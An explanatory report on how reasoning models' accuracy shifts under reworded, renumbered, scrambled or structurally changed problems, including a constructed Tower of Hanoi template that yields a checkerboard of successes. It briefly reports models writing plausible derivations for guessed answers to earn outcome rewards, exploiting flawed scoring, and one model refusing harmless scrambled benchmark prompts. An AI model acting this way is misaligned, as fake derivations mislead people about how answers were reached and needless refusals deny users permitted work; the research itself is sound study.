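# Brittleness of chain-of-thought reasoning and the checkerboard pattern of accuracy

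## Chain of thought, reasoning models and problems with adjustable parameters

A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that a reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in a single attempt in May 2026. Researchers still disagree about what the written steps contribute to such results, and about how well success on one problem predicts success on a slightly different one. Accuracy sometimes alternates between high and low across neighbouring versions of the same problem, which is the checkerboard pattern in this report's title.

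Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a handful of worked examples before each question, and the model imitated them. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the examples showed only answers, the model replied 27. When they also showed steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. The steps helped only when they came before the answer. When the model wrote them afterwards, or wrote a row of dots instead, accuracy was about the same as without them.

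That looks like good evidence that the model uses what it writes, but later findings are less clear-cut. Quanta Magazine reports that William Merrill and colleagues showed in 2024 that strings of dots could, after all, replace a readable chain, and that Weiyan Shi and colleagues found in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models had minimal effect on the answer.

### Training on answers that a program can check

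A reasoning model needs no worked examples in the prompt, because training has already taught it to write out steps. Companies keep most of their methods secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has published a detailed account. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from an ordinary language model. For each training question, the model wrote 16 outputs, each with a chain of thought followed by an answer. A program compared the answer with the known result or ran the model's code on test cases. The model earned rewards only for a correct answer and for placing the chain and the answer between the right markers. The team worked "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself".

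Each output's score, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's mean reward, with the difference divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that all 16 outputs follow the format and 4 of them have the right answer. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. The format reward is the same for every output, so it cancels out. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the outputs with high scores more probable and those with low scores less probable. All four right outputs get the same score, whether the chain contains a sound derivation, two errors that happen to cancel, or a guess with a justification attached.

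Training raised accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains of thought also grew longer and came to include checks and second attempts.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this an outcome reward and contrasts it with a process reward, which scores the intermediate steps. Process rewards are harder to collect, and a model can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. For that reason, Guo and colleagues did not use learned scoring models for reasoning tasks. The danger with outcome rewards, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), is that a model may take the easiest path to the reward by retrieving or guessing the answer and then writing a plausible derivation for it. DeepSeek has since trained a model, presented in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), to check proofs, including its own, in order to get past "the limitations of final-answer-based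 rewards". Outsiders cannot tell how far the leading models of 2026 still depend on outcome rewards.

The method can still be correct. When there are very many possible answers, a sound derivation is nearly the only way to reach the right one, so the reward indirectly favours sound derivations. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that answer-only training encourages correct reasoning on the training problems, but it offers no guarantee for other problems.

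Measured rates of right answers reached through invalid reasoning vary widely, roughly as one would expect. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that led to right answers and found two that were right by coincidence. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that such cases are extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The same models often give faulty reasons when they only have to pick the better of two texts, where guessing is right half the time. Rates look higher on hard science benchmarks than in mathematics. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), between 8.2% and 44.1% of the credited answers from frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, rested on an invalid shortcut.

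Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested more directly whether the chain of thought matters to the answer. They cut the chain off at successive points, forced the model to answer, and measured how far the probability of its eventual answer still had to move. If it hardly moves, the model had in effect settled on the answer before writing anything. After training that rewarded only the final answer on 40 generated tasks, this measure had fallen on 19. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had gained more than 50 points. The result shows that accuracy can rise while the steps become less important. But it is weak evidence about large models on problems that require written reasoning, because the models tested were small and, on the tasks where the chain mattered least, learned about as well without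 one.

### Problems that a program generates

If a right answer reveals so little about the method, one remedy is to ask many closely related questions. Fixed sets of exam problems are poorly suited to this because the size of each problem can't be adjusted, and the questions may have leaked into the training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, reports that human contestants did better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while the models did worse, possibly because they had seen the older questions in training.

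Generated problems get around both difficulties. In the definition that *RLVE* (2025) uses, a family of problems has an input template, a generator that draws the values to fill it, and a verifier, which is a program that checks the answer. For a sorting task the generator draws a length and a list of numbers, and it can go on doing so indefinitely. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, released more than 100 such generators, covering algebra, graphs, logic and games among other things. Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves: 7 moves for 3 disks and 1,023 for 10, under exactly the same rules. (Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine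 that newer models no longer share the failures in the Apple study. The design of the puzzles is useful either way.)

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated word problems with a chosen number of solution steps and a chosen number of irrelevant facts. In a simplified version of one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has supermarkets. The Arts Campus has 4 times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The task is to find the number of meat markets on the Arts Campus. The Science Park has 3 + 1 = 4 Zion Markets, so the Arts Campus has 4 × 4 = 16 meat markets. The full text also contains two irrelevant facts, one of which is the number of supermarkets on the Engineering Campus.

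This family of problems has two adjustable parameters, the number of steps and the number of irrelevant facts. Each combination of values, such as 5 steps and 1 irrelevant fact, is a cell, and accuracy in a cell is the share of its problems that the model gets right. Yang and colleagues combined 2 to 5 steps with 1 to 15 irrelevant facts and tested 100 problems per combination. At 5 steps, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy fell from 43% with one irrelevant fact to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Both models date from 2025, so these figures are historical.

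They also depend on what counts as correct. Here a problem was marked correct only if every written step was; accuracy on the final answer alone held up better. Some of that difference could be luck, because the generator does its arithmetic modulo 5, keeping only the remainder after division by 5, so 16 becomes 1. With only five possible answers, a blind guess has a one in five chance of being right.

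A difficulty bin groups problems of similar size or assumed difficulty and averages their results. Yang and colleagues also sort their problems into light, medium and hard, and for two-step problems "medium" means 3 or 4 irrelevant facts. If a hypothetical model solved 95% of the problems with 3 irrelevant facts and 45% of those with 4, the bin would show 70%, and a reader would think the model was mediocre at both. Many generators are built around bins. *Reasoning Core* (2026) gives each generator a single "difficulty knob" that adjusts underlying factors such as proof depth or the number of variables, and one difficulty level in *RLVE* covers a whole distribution of parameter values. Increasing a problem's size can also change a second parameter. In the River Crossing puzzle of Shojaee and colleagues, the boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs of travellers and three people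 when there are more, so going from three pairs to four also changes the boat's capacity.

### Four kinds of change, and what brittleness means

There are several ways to alter a problem, and each requires something different from the solver. The supermarket problem can illustrate all of them.

| Change | Example | What a competent solver does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Libraries replace supermarkets, and the sentences come in another order | Keeps the answer, 16 |
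| New values in the same structure | The Arts Campus has 7 supermarkets instead of 3 | Recomputes: 7, 8, 32 |
| Structural change | The text no longer gives the number of supermarkets, only that there are 13 fewer of them than meat markets | Changes the method |
| Edit to the model's own chain of thought | The problem stays the same, but the experimenter changes "4 Zion Markets" to "5" in the steps so far | Notices the error and corrects it |

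In the structural example no quantity is known at the start, so a solver cannot work forward from a given number and needs an equation instead. If m is the number of meat markets, there are m − 13 supermarkets and m − 12 Zion Markets, so m = 4(m − 12), which gives 16 again. The generator of Yang and colleagues cannot produce this problem, because it does not allow quantities to depend on each other in a loop. Perfect accuracy on every cell of that family would therefore not show whether a model can set up the equation.

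Some changes are hard to classify. Adding an irrelevant fact makes the text longer but doesn't change the solution, so it requires the same of the model as a rewording. Adding a disk to the Tower of Hanoi counts as a change of values, because the old method still works and only takes longer. Changing the boat's capacity in River Crossing also alters just one number, but it may require a different plan. A change is structural if the old method no longer gives the right answer.

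Unlike the other tests, editing the chain of thought leaves the problem itself unchanged. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) stopped nine open-weight reasoning models partway through problems that all of them could solve, altered their reasoning so far, and let them continue. They tried seven kinds of edit, from false mathematical facts to a pasted paragraph of Wikipedia. In most cases the models recovered almost perfectly, where recovery meant that at least 5 of 8 continuations reached the right answer. The next words after the edit were often some version of "Wait". Recovery took extra reasoning, and the Wikipedia text made the chain at least 53% longer in every model.

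The edit that most consistently lowered accuracy was a paraphrase that removed expressions of doubt from the steps without introducing any errors. The models then continued in the same assured style, usually more briefly and with more wrong answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) covers the harder case of a plausible mistake, with 100 problems that each have one subtle error, such as a flipped sign, at the start of the chain. A model that carries the error forward gets the wrong answer.

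Brittleness is a large loss of accuracy after a change that should make little or no difference to a competent solver. If a problem is only reworded, any loss beyond chance is suspect. New values may require longer arithmetic, so a few more mistakes would not be alarming. If the structure changes, one first has to show that the new problem is about as easy as the old one for someone who picks the right method. If the chain of thought is edited to include an error, one first has to show that the error could be detected.

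Stojanovski and colleagues report that the performance of o3-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, fell by 71.9% on code tasks and 33.8% on graph tasks between easy and hard settings. They suggest that models may be learning solution templates rather than robust strategies. That may be true, but even drops this large can't establish it, because the hard settings are harder for any solver.

Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that "you want an AI system to be able to apply an algorithm reliably". A model's success at one setting of the parameters is a reason to expect success at the next if its chain of thought carries out a general procedure that is correct for every problem in the family, but not if the model is applying a template, a learned routine that gives right answers to only some of those problems.

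## Rewording a problem or changing its numbers without changing its structure

The mildest test of brittleness changes a problem's names, numbers or text layout but keeps the solution method the same. A model that loses accuracy on such a test may have been relying on a template. Arithmetic errors, text that has become hard to read and mistakes in the answer key can also lower the score, and they probably did in several published experiments.

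### New names and numbers in school problems

The best-known experiment of this kind started from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that need only the four basic operations. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. Each template lists the values its variables may take and the conditions they must satisfy, such as giving a whole-number answer. A program then drew 50 variants of each question, making 50 parallel tests of 100 questions each. Here is a shortened version of one question, beside a variant its template allows.

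| | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Sophie puts out toys for her nephew: 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. How many balls are in the tube? | Maria puts out toys for her cousin: 40 blocks, 25 stuffed animals and 30 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 200. How many balls are in the tube? |
| Solution | 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 | 200 − (40 + 25 + 30) = 105 |

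Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, most of them small and all from 2024 or earlier. Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, solved 87% of the original questions. It averaged 88.6% when only the names changed, 83.1% when only the numbers changed, and 79.1% when both changed. Other models' scores barely changed when both names and numbers did: Llama3-8B went from 74.0% to 74.6%, and GPT-4o from 95.0% to 94.9%. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the originals was above the middle of the scores on the variants. The researchers suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data, which would raise scores on the originals without making the models worse at the variants.

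The numbers in the variants also tend to be larger. In the toy problem the original answer is 14, while the template only allows answers from about 85 to 200. But arithmetic explains little of the loss in accuracy, because Gemma2-9B added and subtracted numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. Chance is a bigger concern, because a score on a single set of 100 questions can easily be a few points off. Gemma2-9B's scores on the 50 parallel tests had a standard deviation of 3 points. Chance is unlikely to explain that model's fall of 8 points, but it could explain the falls of one or two points in other models.

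Accuracy fell much further when the team added an irrelevant remark to each problem, with drops ranging from 17.5 points (o1-preview) to 65.7 points (Phi-3-mini). In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Some of the remarks might also mislead a careful pupil. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, which could suggest that the donation affects the answer.

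*Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2026) is a newer experiment with a similar design. It found that changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than in the earlier experiment, and in stronger models. It tested models on 1,121 GSM8K problems with 6,701 variants, and on 268 problems from MATH, a harder collection, with 1,513 variants. The variants differ from the original problems only in their numbers. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent when it wrote out a chain of thought. The last three models are reasoning models.

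| Model | GSM8K originals | GSM8K variants | MATH originals | MATH variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.9 | 44.6 | 32.9 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9 | 72.5 | 84.8 | 52.5 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.0 | 81.1 | 99.9 | 71.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 89.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.3 | 72.6 | 99.9 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 97.0 | 73.8 | 99.6 | 67.6 |

Errors in the answer key may account for a good part of these gaps. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the GSM8K variants and 17% of the MATH variants carry a wrong answer. A perfect solver would lose about 8 points on GSM8K, a third of GPT-OSS-120B's gap there, and about 17 points on MATH, more than half of its gap. Zhou and colleagues also report that removing the faulty variants changes the gaps only modestly, which is surprising given these error rates.

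New numbers can also add a step. If 60 pupils travel in buses of 20, they need 3 buses. With 70 pupils, the division gives 3.5, and the solver has to see that the answer is 4. Between 6% and 9% of the GSM8K material depends on rounding like this. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote a short program for each problem and a computer ran it, accuracy on the variants was 69.2%. Rounding the results automatically raised it to 76.0%.

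When the model writes a program to solve a problem, the program does the arithmetic. For GPT-OSS-120B, this narrowed the GSM8K gap from 24.7 points to 14.5, so arithmetic errors probably caused some of the loss on school problems. The gap on MATH stayed about the same.

### Flip rates and average accuracy

Average accuracy can stay the same even when rewording changes which problems a model solves. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems, but when the problems are reworded, it misses 10 of those and solves 10 it had missed before. Its accuracy is still 80%, although 20 results have changed. A flip is a problem that the model answers correctly in the original and incorrectly in the variant, and the flip rate is the share of all original-variant pairs in which this happens. The change in average accuracy equals the share of problems newly solved minus the flip rate.

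The GSM-Symbolic results allow a rough estimate of how often changing a question's names and numbers changes whether a model solves it. If these changes never mattered, a model would get the same score on all 50 parallel tests. Let pᵢ be the share of variants of question i that the model solves. The variance of its score out of 100 is then the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the questions, and the chance that it solves exactly one of two random variants of question i is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the standard deviation of its score is s points, this chance averages 2s²/100 over the questions. For Llama3-8B, s was 2.9, so it solves only one variant in about 17% of pairs, even though its average score was within a point of its score on the original questions. For GPT-4o the figure is about 7%.

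When a model's accuracy is close to 100%, gains can offset few of the losses. A model that solves 99% of the original problems can gain at most one percentage point from those it had missed, so nearly every change in correctness lowers its average.

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) measured how often a model's answer flips when a problem is reworded. They paired 677 GSM8K problems with variants that either had new character names (341 pairs) or wrote the same numbers differently, such as "5 dollars" for "$5" (336 pairs). The flip rate was 45.1% for Mistral-7B, 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Depending on the model, new names caused flips in 18% to 27% of pairs, and new number formats in 40% to 63%.

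There are reasons to doubt these startling rates. An answer can flip only if the model got the original problem right, so the flip rate can't be higher than the accuracy on the originals. Mistral-7B flipped on 63.1% of the number-format pairs, so it must have solved at least that share of those originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured accuracies of 39.7% and 56.2% on the whole of GSM8K for the instruction-tuned versions released just before and just after it. Differences in the prompt and the selection of problems may account for this. But if the model lost nearly every problem it had solved once "$5" became "5 dollars", a plausible cause is a fault in how the program extracted the answers. The results for names also differ. By the same arithmetic as above, the GSM-Symbolic scores imply that changing only the names flips about 4% of Llama3-8B's answers, whereas Han and colleagues found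 23.5%.

The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. For 60 flips per model, they copied internal activations from the model's run on the original problem into its run on the variant, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 of the 60 flips in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. Flips that look similar can thus arise in quite different ways. Even in Llama-3-8B, the best repair they tried fixed only 12.2% of the flips.

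The number of variants also matters. Zhou and colleagues count a "new error" when a model solves the original problem but misses at least one variant, and each GSM8K problem has about six variants. If the 8% of labels that are wrong were spread evenly, even a perfect solver would appear to fail at least one variant of 39% of the problems.

Zhou and colleagues found that training can greatly reduce new errors while barely narrowing the gap in average accuracy between originals and variants. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K solutions written as programs, its new errors fell from 569 problems to 348, but the gap only narrowed from 14.4 points to 13.7. They call this "consistency without correctness", which is a little harsh because accuracy rose by about five points on both originals and variants.

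### Typos, stray characters and chain of thought

Users make typos and paste in stray characters without changing a question's meaning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made such changes to questions from six multiple-choice tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and logic. They damaged the text (with typos, missing small words or extra spaces), padded the question with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end, added material such as a persona, or had GPT-4o paraphrase the text. To check that the questions could still be answered, they had a language model judge 2,400 of the riskiest cases, and it found crucial information missing or altered in five. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the model 94% of the time.

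The losses given here are for the most harmful change of each kind, so a typical change did less harm. Damaging words lowered every model's score, by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5, and between 7.1 and 9.4 for the open-weight models. Padding did almost no harm to GPT-5, but quotation marks lowered Llama3.1-8B's score by 21.6 points. Padding with spaces raised Claude's score by 1.5 points. Paraphrasing, the change closest to plain rewording, lowered scores by at most 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.2 for the open-weight models, but by 5.7 for GPT-5.

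The typo test is also harsher than it sounds, because by default each word has a 50% chance of being damaged. A model that answers incorrectly may have misread the question.

Romanou and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5's answers with and without a chain of thought under the three most harmful kinds of word damage. Writing out the steps raised accuracy, turning wrong answers into right ones 2.4 times as often as the reverse. But it reduced the model's sensitivity to wording by only about 15%, since the damage still lowered accuracy by 2.38 points with a chain of thought, compared with 2.79 without. The result covers one model, mostly on questions that need less reasoning than a competition problem. A chain of thought can't help much if the model has misread a key word before it starts.

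The study includes a useful way to compare wording with difficulty. For each question and each wording, record 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The total variance of these scores splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt)

V(item) is the variance between questions after averaging each question's scores over its wordings. V(prompt) is the average variance between wordings of the same question. If a model solves two of four questions in every wording, one in half its wordings and one in none, the total variance is 0.234 and V(prompt) is 0.0625, so wording accounts for 27% of the variance. The share was around half in most of the open-weight models and above 25% in the two commercial models. These measured shares are upper limits because the team ran each prompt only once, so run-to-run noise counts as an effect of wording.

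Differences of this size matter when people compare models, because a single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. But some failures have little to do with reasoning. On a programming test, models copied stray spaces from the prompt into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the program didn't run even though its logic was right.

### Competition problems in scrambled text

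Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made harsher changes to harder problems, applying 14 transformations to the AIME 2024 competition problems. Thirteen rewrite the text without changing the mathematics. The other leaves the problem unchanged but places it after unrelated worked problems that fill 75% of the model's context window. For each rewritten problem, the prompt includes the rule and an instruction to restore the original text before solving it. Five of the rules change the words "Find the least prime" as follows:

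| Transformation | Result |
|---|---|
| Double negation | Find the not not least not not prime |
| Reversed word order | prime least the Find |
| Reversed letters in each word | dniF eht tsael emirp |
| Horizontal snake, in two rows | Find the l / emirp tsae |
| Vertical snake, in four rows | Fe·pr / ihl·i / ntetm / d·ase |

In the horizontal snake, the text runs from left to right in one row and back in the next. In the vertical snake, it runs down the first column and up the second. Other rules swap words for their opposites and supply a list of definitions, lay the text around the edge of a rectangle, or interleave two problems by line, word or letter.

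Golikov and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and three closed ones. On average, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 55% for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 41.7%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts. The team suspects that its safety filters flagged the prompts as attempts at manipulation. A refusal is still a failure for the user, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem.

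Changing whole words lowered accuracy fairly little, but breaking words into letters lowered it a great deal. Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell to 0% on the hardest of these rules, such as interleaving two problems letter by letter. The horizontal and vertical snakes help show the cause, because they contain the same problem and the same letters. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the horizontal version and 65% on the vertical one, and Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1%. Language models take in text as tokens, chunks that often span several letters. The vertical layout destroys most of the familiar chunks, which makes the problem harder to read but leaves the mathematics unchanged.

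Each answer also had a limit of 32,000 tokens. Nemotron-7B used an average of 27,000 on the rectangle problems and solved none of them, so some attempts may have reached the limit while still decoding.

To test reasoning without requiring the models to decode scrambled text, the team gave them several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open-weight models and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on a problem that came after others, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely kept their accuracy. This is good evidence that earlier text can disturb later reasoning in some models, but it doesn't show whether a model that failed a scrambled problem misread it or read it correctly and then made a mistake in solving it. Scoring the restored text separately from the answer would test this more directly.

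### From lost accuracy to "the model does not reason"

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise from their results that the models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data. The argument is that changing the names in a problem would not affect a solver who understood it, so a solver whose accuracy varies with the names must be relying on something else.

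That holds for a solver who never slips. A solver who always picks the right method but makes a random mistake in one step out of twenty would get five-step problems right 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. Given two variants of the same problem, this solver would get one right and the other wrong in 35% of cases, about twice the figure for Llama3-8B, without using a template. So we can't distinguish a template from unreliable execution of the right procedure by flips alone. Very short questions, such as the Alice in Wonderland problems discussed later, give fewer chances for such mistakes.

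The kiwi problem is better evidence for a template because the mistake isn't random: two models from different companies made the same needless subtraction, as if a number after the word "but" always had to be used. But o1-preview still scored 77.4% on the questions with irrelevant remarks, while Phi-3-mini scored 18.0%. If all language models could only imitate familiar steps, it would be hard to explain why some lose so much less accuracy than others.

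The same gap limits what we can conclude from the newer tests. The highest flip rates come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest losses from number changes come from a study that included only open-weight models. We can infer little from either result about GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and even less about their successors. It is also unclear whether openness explains the difference between open and closed models, because they probably also differ in size, training and how much they reason before answering. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting lost more on average (5.1 points) than the open-weight Qwen-32B (3.6 points).

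A small loss doesn't prove that a model has a general procedure either. Every variant of the toy problem can be solved by adding the known quantities and subtracting the sum from the total. A model that had learned only that routine, and applied it to anything that looked like a toy problem, would solve them all.

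## What a learned template is and how training produces one

To distinguish a template from a general procedure, let A be the set of problems on which the model uses a learned routine, and V the set on which that routine gives the right answer when carried out without mistakes. The routine is a template if V contains some but not all of A, and a general procedure if V contains the whole problem family. V is defined for mistake-free execution because an occasional mistake in carrying out a procedure doesn't make it less general.

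Whether a routine is a template depends partly on how the model uses it. A model might have one method for odd numbers and another for even numbers, and always pick the right one. Neither method is a template, even though neither works for every number, because the model never uses a method on numbers where that method fails.

### A template for the Tower of Hanoi

The following routine is a constructed example, not a description of any real model. The tower starts on peg A, and the task is to move it to peg B or peg C. On every odd-numbered move, the solver moves the smallest disk one step along the cycle A → C → B → A. On every even-numbered move, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. With two disks, the smallest goes from A to C, the larger from A to B, and the smallest from C to B, so the tower ends on B. With three disks, the routine takes seven moves and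 the tower ends on C. The routine then stops, because once the whole tower is on one peg, only the smallest disk can move.

The final peg depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. The smallest disk makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, and every three of its own moves bring it back to A. It ends on C if dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, which happens when n is odd, and on B if the remainder is 2, which happens when n is even.

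| Disks | Moves of the smallest disk | Remainder | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | fails | solves |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | solves | fails |
| 5 | 16 | 1 | fails | solves |
| 6 | 32 | 2 | solves | fails |

Success and failure form an exact checkerboard across disk counts and targets. Difficulty can't explain the pattern, because the routine moves five disks to C, which takes 31 moves, but fails to move four disks there, which would take only 15. Averaging over the two targets would give 50% accuracy at every size. Testing only target C with 3, 5 and 7 disks would give 100%, and might lead someone to conclude that the solver had mastered the puzzle.

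One extra rule turns this template into a general procedure. Before the first move, the solver checks whether the number of disks is odd or even. If it is odd, the smallest disk goes first to the target peg, and if it is even, to the other free peg. The smallest disk then keeps cycling in the same direction. Reversing the cycle swaps the roles of B and C, so the solver can reach either target with any number of disks. Because the template lacks only the initial check, a failed attempt still makes only legal moves and ends with a complete tower on the wrong peg.

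The same puzzle separates a template from two other things that a model might have learned.

| What the solver has learned | Example | Where it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | The list of seven moves that takes 3 disks to C | On that one problem |
| Rough heuristic | "Put a disk on the target peg whenever you can" | On scattered problems, with no guarantee in most cells |
| Template | The fixed cycle | In every cell where the parity fits |
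| General procedure | The cycle, with its direction chosen by parity | In every cell |

Unlike a memorised answer, the template works on problems the solver has never seen. It would move 101 disks to peg C, given enough time. Success on problems much larger than those in training therefore doesn't prove that a model has a general procedure.

### Finding the edge of a routine

To test whether a model uses a particular template, an investigator proposes a routine, perhaps after reading some chains of thought, and works out in which settings it would be valid. The investigator then gives the model problems of about equal difficulty from inside and outside those settings. If the model uses the template, accuracy should drop outside them, and the wrong answers should be the ones the routine produces. In the Tower of Hanoi, these would be complete towers on the wrong peg. A solver that applied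 the general procedure but sometimes slipped would instead produce illegal moves and half-built towers, and more of them as the number of disks grew, whether that number was odd or even.

Such an edge can be far from where people would expect it. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, each from a random starting board. In this puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model failed on only two of 3,000 new random boards. But it failed on a board one move away from the solution, and it started moving tiles on a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

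The model failed on nearly solved boards because it was trained on random ones. Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably include none. The training solutions do pass through nearly solved positions, but always at the end of a long list of moves. The model had evidently not learned that the right move depends only on the current board. Most difficulty scales would not predict these failures, because they occur on the easiest problems.

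The edge can sometimes be calculated from the training data. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching as swapping pieces of input that have had the same effect. Suppose that in the training data, the inputs "a, b, e" and "c, d, e" both give 7, and "a, b, g" gives 3. Because "a, b" and "c, d" had the same effect before e, the one context they share, a learner can guess that "c, d, g" also gives 3. The coverage of a training set is every input that a learner can reach from the training examples by such swaps.

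To test the idea, Chang and colleagues trained small models on made-up tables of symbols. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long the models trained. Inside it, accuracy was higher when more shared contexts supported a swap. Accuracy on inputs with weak support improved late or not at all, so the boundary of the coverage can be blurred in practice.

However, the failure outside the coverage was unavoidable because the tables were random and nothing in the training data could reveal a missing entry. A human would have had to guess too. The Tower of Hanoi is different because a solver can work out the right direction from the rules. A failure suggests a template only if the solver had enough information to do better.

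### Why training can settle on a template

Suppose that a model trains only on towers with an odd number of disks and target C. The fixed cycle and the general procedure then produce the same moves and earn the same rewards. Nothing in the training favours checking parity, and the cycle is simpler without the check. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) makes the same point about small models trained on bracket puzzles: without some further signal, nothing favours a solution more robust than training and selection require.

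The best-known attempt to observe this is DataAlchemy, an artificial environment of letter puzzles. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built it so that they would know everything a model had seen. Each problem consists of a short string of letters and a list of operations. Operation R replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. Operation S moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and "R, then S", the correct chain of thought is NCCY, and the answer is CCYN. They trained models from scratch on such chains, then tested them on problems with a different task, length or format.

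With two operations, there are four possible two-step tasks. The table shows how a model trained on some of them performed on another.

| Trained on | Tested on | Chain right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, RS, SR | SS | 100% | 0.01% |
| RS, SR, SS | RR | 100% | 0.01% |
| RS | SR | 0% | 100% |
| SR | RS | 0% | 100% |

On the new task SS, the model carried out the first step perfectly but almost always got the answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues explain that it followed the most similar sequence from its training. They give an example of the same error from a model trained only on RS. When asked to apply R twice to HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC, but then applied S and answered HFCU. The rare right answers look like luck. For a word such as ANAN, both operations give NANA, but only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter words behave this way, or 0.006%, which rounds to the 0.01% in the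 table.

In the last two rows, the model wrote the wrong chain but still got every answer right, because applying R and S in either order gives the same result. The team then replaced R with an operation that reverses the word. The order of reversing and shifting affects the result, and the model got every chain and every answer wrong.

These mistakes are to be expected from a model trained only on RS, because "always apply R and then S" fits its training data perfectly and nothing in that data shows that the two symbols can occur in any other combination. The first two rows are much better evidence, because those models were trained on each operation in both positions. After the first step of SS, the model only has to apply S to a four-letter word, which it had done many times in the task RS. It would have succeeded if its second step had depended only on the latest word and the remaining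 operation, so that step must have depended on something earlier in the text.

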